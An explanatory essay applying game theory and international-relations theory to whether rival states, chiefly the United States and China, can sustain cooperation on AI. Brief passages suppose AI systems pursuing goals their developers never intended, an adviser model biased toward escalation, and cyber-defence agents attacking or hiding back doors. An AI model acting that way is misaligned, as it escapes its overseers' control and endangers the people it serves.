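# Can institutions sustain cooperation among AI systems built by rival states?

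## The problem: rivals, their AI systems and no common authority

Rival states might each be safer if all of them limited how they build and use artificial intelligence (AI), but no authority above them can enforce such a bargain. The most important rivals in late 2026 are the United States and China. Companies in the two countries train the world's strongest AI models, and both countries have expressed concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for such cooperation problems long before modern AI, with trade, money and nuclear weapons in mind.

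### Anarchy, institutions and regimes

If a supplier breaks a contract, the customer can sue, and a court can enforce its judgment. If a state breaks a treaty, an international court may rule against it, but nobody can force a state like the United States or China to obey. Political scientists call this condition anarchy. They mean only that no authority above states can enforce agreements, and relations between states can still be quite orderly.

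States follow common rules in many areas even though no authority enforces them. Realists, who explain world politics by the power and self-interest of states, would expect such rules to fail whenever a strong state found them inconvenient. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) called states' compliance at least an apparent anomaly for realist theory.

Such a body of rules is usually called a regime. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), the political scientist Stephen Krasner defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" in one area of international relations. States may write these down or leave them implicit. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, while rules are specific requirements and prohibitions. Decision-making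 procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out joint choices.

The protection of diplomats is a familiar case. Governments believe they need envoys who can work safely even in hostile capitals (a principle), so a host owes foreign envoys protection (a norm). Its police may not arrest them or force their way into the embassy (rules), and a host that no longer wants an envoy there expels that person (a procedure). No world police force enforces any of this, but each government has its own diplomats in the other's capital, which gives it a good reason to comply. Krasner used the same regime to show how rules decay. Spies pose as diplomats and governments bug embassies, but because they do it secretly, the basic norm survives. The seizure of American diplomats in Tehran in 1979, with the Iranian government's approval, was an open attack on the diplomatic regime itself.

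In Krasner's account, agreements are ad hoc and often one-shot, and regimes exist to make them easier. If Washington and Beijing arranged one six-month halt to large training runs during a crisis, that would be an agreement, whereas a lasting practice of declaring and inspecting training runs and settling disputes about them would be a regime. An institution, in the same sense, is a lasting set of rules, norms and procedures that states expect each other to follow in one area, with or without an organisation to run it. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, uses it only for organisations, from the World Health Organization to looser groups such as the G7.

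Krasner also argued that a regime cannot help where each state cares only about the difference between its own gains and its rival's, because one side's win is then the other's loss. He pointed to Robert Jervis's observation that regimes are rare in security, which comes closer to that condition than most economic matters do. The prospects for an AI regime therefore depend on what the rivals stand to gain and lose, which game theory can represent compactly.

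### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, devised its best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other.

Two states each decide whether to hold back a dangerous line of AI development (cooperate) or press on with it (defect). A state that defects alone gets 5. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A state that cooperates alone gets 0. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lists game theorists' names for these payoffs, in the same order: temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. The numbers are arbitrary, and for a single round only their order matters.

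Now take one state's view. If the rival cooperates, defecting pays 5 against 3. If the rival defects, defecting pays 1 against 0. Defecting is better either way, the rival reasons likewise, and both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Promises do not help, because a state that believes its rival's promise can earn 5 by breaking its own. (Repeated play can change the calculation, since a state that cheats today may pay for it later.)

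In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather have half a stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Swapping the top two payoffs in the first game turns it into a stag hunt, because mutual cooperation is then worth more than cheating.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
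|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 5 each |
| One defects alone | 5 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 3 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in which neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. A state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. If it puts that probability at p, cooperating earns 5p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more on average at every value of p.

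An institution therefore has to do something different in each game. In a stag hunt, it has to give each state confidence that its rival will cooperate, through inspections or declarations, because a state with that confidence has no wish to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same confidence makes cheating more tempting, so the institution has to change the payoffs. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that it could, because no realistic commitment would be large enough to reorder the payoffs if states think their survival is at stake.

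### Which game the AI race resembles

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. A country that keeps to the baseline pace still has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates.

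When both countries are cautious, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c, so it does better than under mutual caution whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. In that case the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in a stag hunt, which is a coordination game.

To illustrate the switch with invented values, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 2 before counting the shared danger, c. With c at 1, a country gets 7 for accelerating alone, 6 if both are cautious, 5 if both accelerate and 3 for being cautious alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising c to 3 and changing nothing else makes these payoffs 5, 6, 3 and 1, so mutual caution becomes the best result for either country. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate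 too, getting 3 instead of 1.

Much of the disagreement among analysts is about the size of c. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous for everyone that it is a "trust dilemma", their term for the stag hunt. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also choose the stag hunt, but the benefit they expect from cooperation is more modest. It consists partly of avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the other's threat. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) instead starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each country sabotages the other.

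*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which one state can be ahead of the other. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and it measures the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally strong states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race if they put the harm below about 1.6 safe wins. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, pausing together and racing together are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is ahead, another outcome is possible, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake. The exact thresholds deserve little weight, since they rest on the 15 per cent figure and on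 a contest that happens only once. The order of the outcomes is more useful. As fear of losing control rises, equally strong states go from racing, to a range where the outcome depends on trust, to pausing.

Which of the two games applies depends on what governments believe about the danger and the prize, and their beliefs may differ. Suppose Beijing sees a stag hunt and Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma. Washington will defect, and Beijing, if it foresees this, will defect too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment, which is a large assumption about two governments that distrust each other, and they list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model.

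### Three roles for AI

In all of these models, the players are states and AI is what they compete over, which is only one of the roles AI can have.

An agreement between rival states can limit their AI systems. For example, two governments might agree that no developer in either country may use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Humans would negotiate this cap and either keep it or break it.

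AI can also advise or negotiate for a state. For example, if two warships collide at night, a defence ministry's language model might draft and rank five responses before the minister wakes. The minister still decides, but chooses from options the model wrote. If the model is biased towards escalation or leaves out a quiet apology, it affects the crisis even though it has no power to act.

Finally, AI can act on a state's behalf. Suppose two rivals each let an AI agent defend their computer networks without waiting for human approval, and the agents meet on a telecoms company's servers in a third country. Each detects an unfamiliar program probing the same machine. Each can withdraw, warn the other about an intruder that threatens them both, or attack, and officials learn of the choice afterwards.

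Current AI models already have some of the skills needed to attack a rival's computer networks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether a Chinese model, Kimi K3, could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack on its own in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test provides little evidence about how two AI agents would treat each other.

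### Governments, laboratories and systems

A state-backed AI system is one that a state builds, owns, directs or protects, including one that a private company makes under that state's jurisdiction. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both fit this definition. But neither is simply an arm of its government, which complicates the view of the rivalry as a two-player contest.

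Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also plays a domestic game with a four-year election cycle, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. Laboratories compete with firms at home as well as abroad. Players in the simulation games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) fell into races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies arose especially when governments gave firms broad autonomy and ignored the risks. Abraham and colleagues leave out these domestic pressures by assuming that countries guide what their firms do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, by contrast, treat companies as parties in their own right. Their contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) proposes an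 "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI.

The AI systems are parties in a weaker sense. Developers train a model rather than writing out its goals line by line, so it may pursue something that neither the company nor the government intended. A promise between two governments binds at most those governments. It does not guarantee that the company will comply, or that its system will then behave as the company expects.

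### The United States and China in late 2026

American companies have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked at models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led these models with a score of 337 on a general index of ability. The best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the gap by this measure was about three months.

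The gap has been smaller on some measures. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis when it came out in October. That put it ahead of three American flagship models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Government testers have found wider gaps. CAISI put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the American leaders. In the simulated network attack of July 2026, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Both tests predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

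All of these figures exclude unreleased models, so the true gap between the two countries may be larger or smaller. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months under American chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

A gap of a few months makes cooperation harder. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to speed up is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, because a small gain in speed can then decide the race. A side that is only slightly ahead can also hardly pause without wondering whether the other has paused too. But a small gap does not prove that both sides are racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted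 to beat the United States to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The two governments held talks on AI in 2026 against this background.

This raises three questions. Can institutions keep rival states cooperating on AI, given that each must be able to check that the other keeps its word? Do AI advisers make the states that consult them more or less cooperative? Would AI systems that act for rival states cooperate with each other? The answers could easily differ. For example, two governments might honour a cap on training for years while their cyber-defence agents fought every time they met.

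## How institutions can sustain cooperation without an enforcer

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each state defects even if it has promised to cooperate. But rival states seldom meet only once. A government that breaks an agreement this year will have to deal with the same rival next year, and the rival will remember. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) argued that self-interested players can cooperate without a central authority if they are likely enough to meet again and care enough about what happens when they do. Much of the case for institutions builds on this result, because a state can reward or punish its rival only if it knows what the rival did, and institutions can help it find out.

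### The shadow of the future

A payoff next year is usually worth less than the same payoff today, partly because people are impatient and partly because the relationship may end before then. The discount factor, δ, combines both effects in a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If a government values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 10 per cent chance that its dealings with the rival will have ended by then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A high δ means a long "shadow of the future", the usual term for how much expected later dealings weigh in a decision made now.

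Now let both states follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect in every round after that. Let T be the payoff from defecting alone, C the payoff from joint cooperation and P the payoff from joint defection. A state that always cooperates gets C in every round, so its discounted total is

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats gets T once and P from then on:

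T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cheating does not pay as long as the cooperator's total is at least as large as the cheat's. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the minimum δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4, so both states cheat and the agreement fails. The condition assumes that a state cares about its own payoff and not about its lead over the rival, which realists dispute.

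The calculation does not require goodwill. Axelrod illustrated this with the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, against the orders of their high commands. By one estimate, this happened in about a third of British divisions' trench tours. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could expect retaliation for a breach. In a mobile war, a unit would meet a different enemy at every engagement, so it would not have this reason to hold back.

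Permanent retaliation is easy to analyse but a poor policy, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each side misreads 1 per cent of the other's moves, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a misreading is only about 13 per cent. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, was more successful, winning both of the computer tournaments in which Axelrod set strategies against each other.

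But because tit for tat forgives, an opponent can alternate between cheating and making amends. With a sucker's payoff of 0, δ has to reach two-thirds to make this unattractive. Tit for tat can also turn one defection into a feud, as each retaliation provokes the next. Axelrod suggested that returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" might work better.

### What an institution adds to reciprocity

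Governments often cannot tell whether a rival has cheated, whereas soldiers in a trench knew when the other side had fired. Governments also may not agree on what counts as cheating. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) gave the example of détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The two governments had signed a set of basic principles but held very different views of what would violate them.

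Written rules can narrow such disagreements. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO kept a common list of goods and technologies that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union. Only the sale of a listed item was a breach, so other sales did not call for retaliation, even if another member disliked them.

A limit on the computing power used to train AI would need definitions of this kind. Suppose the limit applies to a single training run. A company might stay below it by training a model in several stages, or by training it on a stronger model's outputs. If Washington considers this cheating and Beijing does not, Beijing will see Washington's retaliation as the first defection.

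Institutions can also supply information about what each side has done. Axelrod noted that for years nobody could reliably tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes, which stood in the way of a ban on all nuclear tests. An institution that shares measurements or arranges inspections makes the threat of retaliation more credible, though inspections can also do harm if they expose secrets.

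Keohane's 1982 article on the demand for regimes argues that governments also want them because they make agreements easier to reach. A standing committee with agreed procedures and shared data means negotiators don't have to start again with every dispute. The more issues two governments have to settle, the more useful such a committee is.

How a state treats one country affects its reputation with others. Axelrod observed that when Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982, Spain could draw conclusions about Gibraltar and China about Hong Kong. If an institution publishes its findings, every government that might later make a deal with a cheat can see the breach. Oye likewise argued that publicising an agreement reduces the gain from breaking it.

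None of these methods forces anyone to comply. Keohane thought regimes help self-interested states cooperate in a decentralised way, and he rejected the view that they are weak substitutes for a world government. Oye writes that Axelrod and Keohane concluded in a joint 1985 essay that regimes can reinforce reciprocity, and that states have improved their prospects by using both.

Institutions can easily get credit for behavior that would have happened anyway. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) distinguished cooperation, in which governments adjust their policies to one another, from harmony, in which the policies each government chooses in its own interest already suit the others. American and Chinese companies would be in harmony if they both held back a model because they feared it would harm their own customers. Compliance with a treaty that banned only such models would be excellent,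 but it would be poor evidence that the parties would comply if they were tempted to cheat. The opposite case is deadlock, in which at least one side would rather race than accept mutual restraint. No inspection system can help there, because the two sides have no common interest in restraint.

Reciprocity also requires a government that can change course. Oye pointed out that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint. AI companies with half-built data centres would have similar reasons to resist a slowdown. If their government let them exceed a limit during a dispute, they might also resist returning to it afterwards.

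### Cheating that comes to light late

The condition δ ≥ 0.5 assumes that the victim responds in the very next round. Suppose instead that the cheat collects T for L rounds before the victim finds out and retaliates. The cheat's total is then T for L rounds and P for all the rounds after them, and the same algebra gives

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, cooperation survives only if δ^L is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperation survives a detection lag of six rounds (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Keeping the agreement is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-round lag and 30.9 with a seven-round lag. Axelrod concluded that an arms control agreement can be stable only if the parties can detect violations soon enough.

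Detection may also depend on chance. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved an exact condition for sustaining cooperation when each round of cheating has some probability of raising an alarm and an alarm ends cooperation for good. With the payoffs used here, that probability must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is one in nine when δ is 0.9 and two in three when δ is 0.6.

A cheat who faces a one-in-nine chance of being caught each round goes undetected for nine rounds on average, longer than the fixed lag of six rounds that the same states could tolerate. Uncertainty helps the inspector because discovery may come at once and early losses matter most. But the result assumes no false alarms. It also requires values for δ and the chance of detection, neither of which, Dasdan acknowledges, has been measured for AI development. He hypothesizes that at least one developer or state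 would fail to meet the condition where monitoring is difficult.

AI might seem to make these conditions easier to meet, because AI systems can deal with each other so quickly. Axelrod emphasised that δ is the value of the next move's payoff relative to the current one's, however much time separates the two moves. If a payoff two years away is worth half as much as one today, states that interact every two years have a δ of 0.5, which is barely enough to meet the conditions. If they interact every month, δ rises to about 0.97. Two AI agents that exchange messages a thousand times a second would have a δ very close to 1.

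Shorter rounds do not help, though, if discovery takes as long as before. Suppose it takes two years to find out that a rival has cheated. With monthly rounds, L is 24, and 0.9715 to the 24th power is 0.5 again, so the states are no better off than when they met every two years. Two cyber-defence agents can face the same problem. If one attacks openly, the other can respond within milliseconds, and tit for tat has a good chance of working. But if it plants a back door that nobody finds for three months, millions of apparently cooperative exchanges may take place before the other can respond.

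How much a state gains by defecting during the lag also matters. Suppose faster AI progress raises the payoff from defecting alone from 5 to 9, and the victim loses as much as the defector gains. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and states can tolerate only much shorter lags.

| Value of δ per round | Longest tolerable lag when cheating pays 5 | Longest tolerable lag when cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
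| 0.7 | 1 round | None |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds | 1 round |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds | 28 rounds |

All of these figures assume that a state caught cheating gets only the joint-defection payoff from then on. Oye stressed that repeated play requires payoffs that stay roughly the same from round to round, and that a successful surprise attack changes them. An AI breakout, a secret defection that wins a lead before the rival can respond, could also change them. If the lead gives the cheating state 3 in every later round instead of 1, retaliation leaves it no worse off in those rounds than if it had cooperated. The threshold then rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 1, so no δ below 1 can sustain cooperation. The prospects for an AI agreement therefore depend heavily on whether the inspected state could gain a lasting lead before the inspectors noticed.

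### Small steps and linked issues

Negotiators can reduce the temptation to cheat by dividing a large exchange into small ones. Oye imagined a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. If the buyer pays everything in advance, the seller could gain a lot by not delivering. If they split the sale into a series of payments and deliveries, neither side can gain much from a single breach, and either would lose the rest of the deal by cheating. After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the American diplomat Henry Kissinger arranged Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai in stages, which Egypt matched with steps towards normal relations.

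Two states could open their data centres to inspectors one site at a time, each waiting for the other to open a site before opening its next. This would limit what either could lose if the other cheated. They would still be tempted to cheat at the final site, unless they had something to gain from each other afterwards.

Another method is issue linkage, which links agreements in different areas so that a state that cheats on one also loses the benefits of the others. Suppose states have one agreement that limits AI training and another on trade. A state that cheated on the training limit would gain 3 at once and then lose 2 in every later round. Cheating on the trade agreement would gain it 1 at once and then lose it 3 in every later round.

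At a δ of 0.5, the discounted value of one unit lost in every later round is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1. The total future loss from cheating therefore equals the loss per round, which is 2 for the AI agreement (A) and 3 for the trade agreement (B). Cheating on the AI agreement gains 3, so that agreement fails on its own. Cheating on the trade agreement gains only 1, so that agreement holds. If cheating on either agreement ends both, a state that cheats on both gains 4 and loses 5, and a state that cheats only on the AI agreement gains 3 and loses 5. Both agreements therefore hold.

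| Agreement | Immediate gain from cheating | Future loss at δ = 0.5 | Future loss at δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI training) | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| B (trade) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A and B linked | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |

The last column shows how linkage can backfire. If δ falls to 0.4, perhaps because a new government gives less weight to the future, the linked agreements fail because a state can gain 4 by cheating on both and would lose only 3.3. The trade agreement would have survived on its own, but the states lose it too because they linked it to a limit on AI that was too tempting to break.

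Linkage can also spread a dispute when nobody has cheated. Suppose American analysts mistake a Chinese weather-forecasting centre for a secret training site. The mistake would endanger the AI agreement even without linkage, but with linkage it would also stop trade, and companies that had nothing to do with AI would begin pressing their governments to retaliate. Linkage suits issues where breaches are easy to recognise and is riskier where evidence is ambiguous, as it often would be with AI.

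### A known last round

Suppose two states know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, both defect because there is no later round in which cooperation could be rewarded. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It leads both players to defect from the start whenever they know the number of rounds, however large.

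Oye thought the objection had limited importance for international relations, because governments usually do not know when their dealings will end. Cooperation also does not unravel in a stag hunt, where two states that trust each other will cooperate even in the last round.

Governments can still come to believe that their dealings with a rival will soon end. Oye noted that leaders in their final term are likely to give the future less weight. Axelrod warned against trying to drive a rival into bankruptcy, because a state that expects to be much weaker later has reason to fight now. His example was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which followed American economic sanctions. If Beijing believed that Washington meant its chip export controls to keep China behind for good, it too would have less reason to value later dealings.

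The arrival of superintelligence could be a last round of this kind. If one side expects to gain permanent control over the other, it has no reason to fear retaliation after that point. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen, so strict backward induction does not apply, but the possibility still lowers δ. If two states that would otherwise have an annual δ of 0.95 both see a 20 per cent chance each year that the race will end for good, δ falls to 0.76, and cooperation can survive a detection lag of two years but not three. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, δ falls to 0.475, and cooperation fails even if each would discover cheating within a year. A government that expects a decisive breakthrough soon may therefore refuse an agreement that it would have kept if it expected slower progress.

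### More than two players

Oye gave several reasons why cooperation generally becomes harder as the number of players grows. Bargaining takes longer, and common interests are harder to identify. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot tell cooperation from cheating. If each state independently has a 95 per cent chance of being reliable in these respects, the chance that all of them are reliable is 90 per cent for two states and 36 per cent for twenty.

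Punishment is also more difficult in a larger group. Between two states, retaliation hurts only the cheat, but in a larger group it may also hurt members that kept their word, and they may then retaliate. A government can aim a tariff at one country, but if it retaliates by speeding up its AI development, it cannot easily leave other countries unaffected. Members of a larger group may also hope that their cheating will go unnoticed.

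The temptation to defect can also grow with the number of players. Dasdan describes models in which defection brings the defector a fixed gain and does a fixed total harm that is shared equally by everyone. A defector bears half of the harm when there are two players but only a twentieth when there are twenty, so it has less reason to cooperate in the larger group.

One remedy is to start with fewer states. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover the leading developers, and each government could direct its response at the other. But outsiders can undermine it. Oye contrasted a trade deal, which two countries can carry out on their own, with an embargo, which a single outside supplier can defeat by selling the critical technology. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities resembles the embargo. If a developer in a third country released the weights of a powerful model,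 anyone could use it, including states that had agreed not to build one.

Different groups of states could instead handle different problems. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a collection of overlapping bodies with no central authority, some open to every country and others limited to small groups. Cooperation is easier to sustain in small groups. But the paper warned that states could pick whichever body suited them or set up competing ones, which it considered especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. If two bodies define cheating differently, states lose the shared definition that is an institution's most basic contribution to reciprocity.

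### Possible cooperation and likely cooperation

The folk theorem is the general result behind all of these calculations. Dasdan cites the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can detect and punish deviations well enough, repeated play can sustain any division of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Steady cooperation is one of these outcomes.

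Many other arrangements can also be sustained. For example, two states might both cooperate in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth one defects while the other keeps cooperating. With the payoffs above, the exploiting state averages 3.5 per round and the exploited one 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get from permanent conflict, so the threat of permanent conflict can sustain even this unequal arrangement. Rival states can therefore agree that restraint is better than a race but still disagree about which of them should show more restraint.

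Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the states are, because neither gains by cooperating alone with a rival that always defects. Axelrod proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. A state does well to cooperate with a rival that would answer a single defection by defecting forever, but to defect against one that never cooperates. Each state therefore needs to know which kind of rival it faces.

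The theorem does not explain how two distrustful governments would reach the cooperative outcome. Oye, following the economist Thomas Schelling, remarked that such solutions may "stabilize convergent expectations among mathematicians" and still have little influence on international politics. These solutions matter only if states can reach them in simpler ways.

Axelrod's tournaments offer some evidence that players get better at reciprocity after seeing it succeed. Game theorists wrote fourteen of the strategies in the first tournament, and a fifteenth chose at random. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned each player 3 points a move and steady mutual defection 1, but the entrants averaged only 2.10. After Axelrod circulated the results, 62 people from six countries submitted strategies for a second tournament, and the average rose to 2.60. The game had exact rules and full information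 about past moves, so two governments would probably find this lesson harder to apply.

A regime may be one of the simpler ways to sustain cooperation without an enforcer. Because expectations converge around it, it can single out one of the many possible cooperative arrangements. If both governments know the specific limit on training and the specific response to a breach, each can predict the other better than if it had to infer these rules from the other's conduct.

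Someone still has to create the regime. Keohane argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that they can therefore outlast the conditions in which they began. The economic regimes he studied took shape under American leadership after 1945, and many of the countries in them relied on the United States for military protection, whereas China does not. Keohane believed that states could create regimes without a dominant power if their shared interests were important enough, but he did not think it would be easy, and his evidence came mostly from economic relations among allies.

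## The realist objections and the replies

Keohane and other institutionalists accept the realists' starting point of self-interested states under anarchy, but draw more hopeful conclusions. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, grants that rivals sometimes cooperate, but thinks cooperation is hard to achieve and harder to sustain. States can hurt each other and can never be certain of each other's intentions, so each has to worry that its partner will cheat, and also that a partner that keeps the bargain will gain more from it. The theory of repeated games usually leaves out this second worry.

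### Relative gains

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the realist Kenneth Waltz argued that insecure states must ask who will gain more from a deal, because a rival could use its larger share to threaten them. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) used this point to argue that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy inhibits cooperation.

Suppose that a state values its own payoff minus k times its rival's. If k is 0, it ignores how the rival does, and if k is 1, it cares only about the gap between them. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is now worth 3 − 3k and mutual defection 1 − k. Cheating alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing. The condition for sustaining cooperation by permanent retaliation becomes

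δ ≥ (2 + 3k)/(4 + k).

| k | Minimum δ | Longest tolerable detection lag when δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 4 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 2 rounds |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 round |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Even a moderate concern for relative gains makes an agreement much more fragile. At k = 1, where a state cares only about the gap between its gains and its rival's, cooperation is impossible. The gap is zero whether both states cooperate or both defect, so a state has nothing to lose by cheating.

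Nobody has measured k for the United States and China, but policy offers some hints. A government that gives up one unit of its own income to deny its rival two is acting as if k were at least 0.5. The United States makes a trade of this kind when it restricts chip exports, giving up sales by American firms to slow Chinese AI. Relative gains can matter even between allies. Mearsheimer cites Michael Mastanduno's finding that they helped shape American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. They probably matter at least as much between military rivals.

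But k need not be fixed. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face rather than to their preferences. If war is so damaging that force is no longer a realistic option, a rival's extra income is much less threatening. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about AI in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, even if AI made either the United States or China far richer, that country still could not conquer the other.

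Powell did not persuade Mearsheimer, who noted that the superpowers had huge nuclear arsenals during the Cold War and still competed intensely over relative gains. For the United States and China, k, the sensitivity to relative gains, is therefore probably well above zero, though nuclear weapons give both governments some reason to keep it below the level that would rule out cooperation.

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because a state with several rivals can protect itself by forming coalitions. But he conceded that the problem remains serious between two states. Since two countries are so far ahead in AI, his reply only partly answers the objection.

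Concern for relative gains threatens cooperation much less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. If mutual cooperation is worth 5 and defecting alone is worth 3, a state prefers to cheat a cooperating rival only when k, the weight it puts on the rival's gains, exceeds 0.4. Even at k = 0.5, a discount factor (δ) of 0.2 can sustain cooperation, compared with 0.78 in the prisoner's dilemma.

A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, but the danger has to be greater if states care about relative gains. Suppose again that a defection by either state costs both of them an amount c. A state that cares about relative gains partly discounts this harm because its rival suffers too, so the harm reduces its valuation by only (1 − k)c. For cheating on a cooperating rival to stop paying even once, c must be at least

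(2 + 3k)/(1 − k).

This comes to 2 when k is 0, 7 when k is 0.5 and 17 when k is 0.75. When k is 1, no harm is large enough, because the state would regard the destruction of both countries as a draw. Realists, who say that states want above all to survive, should not expect a government to think this way about a danger that could kill everyone.

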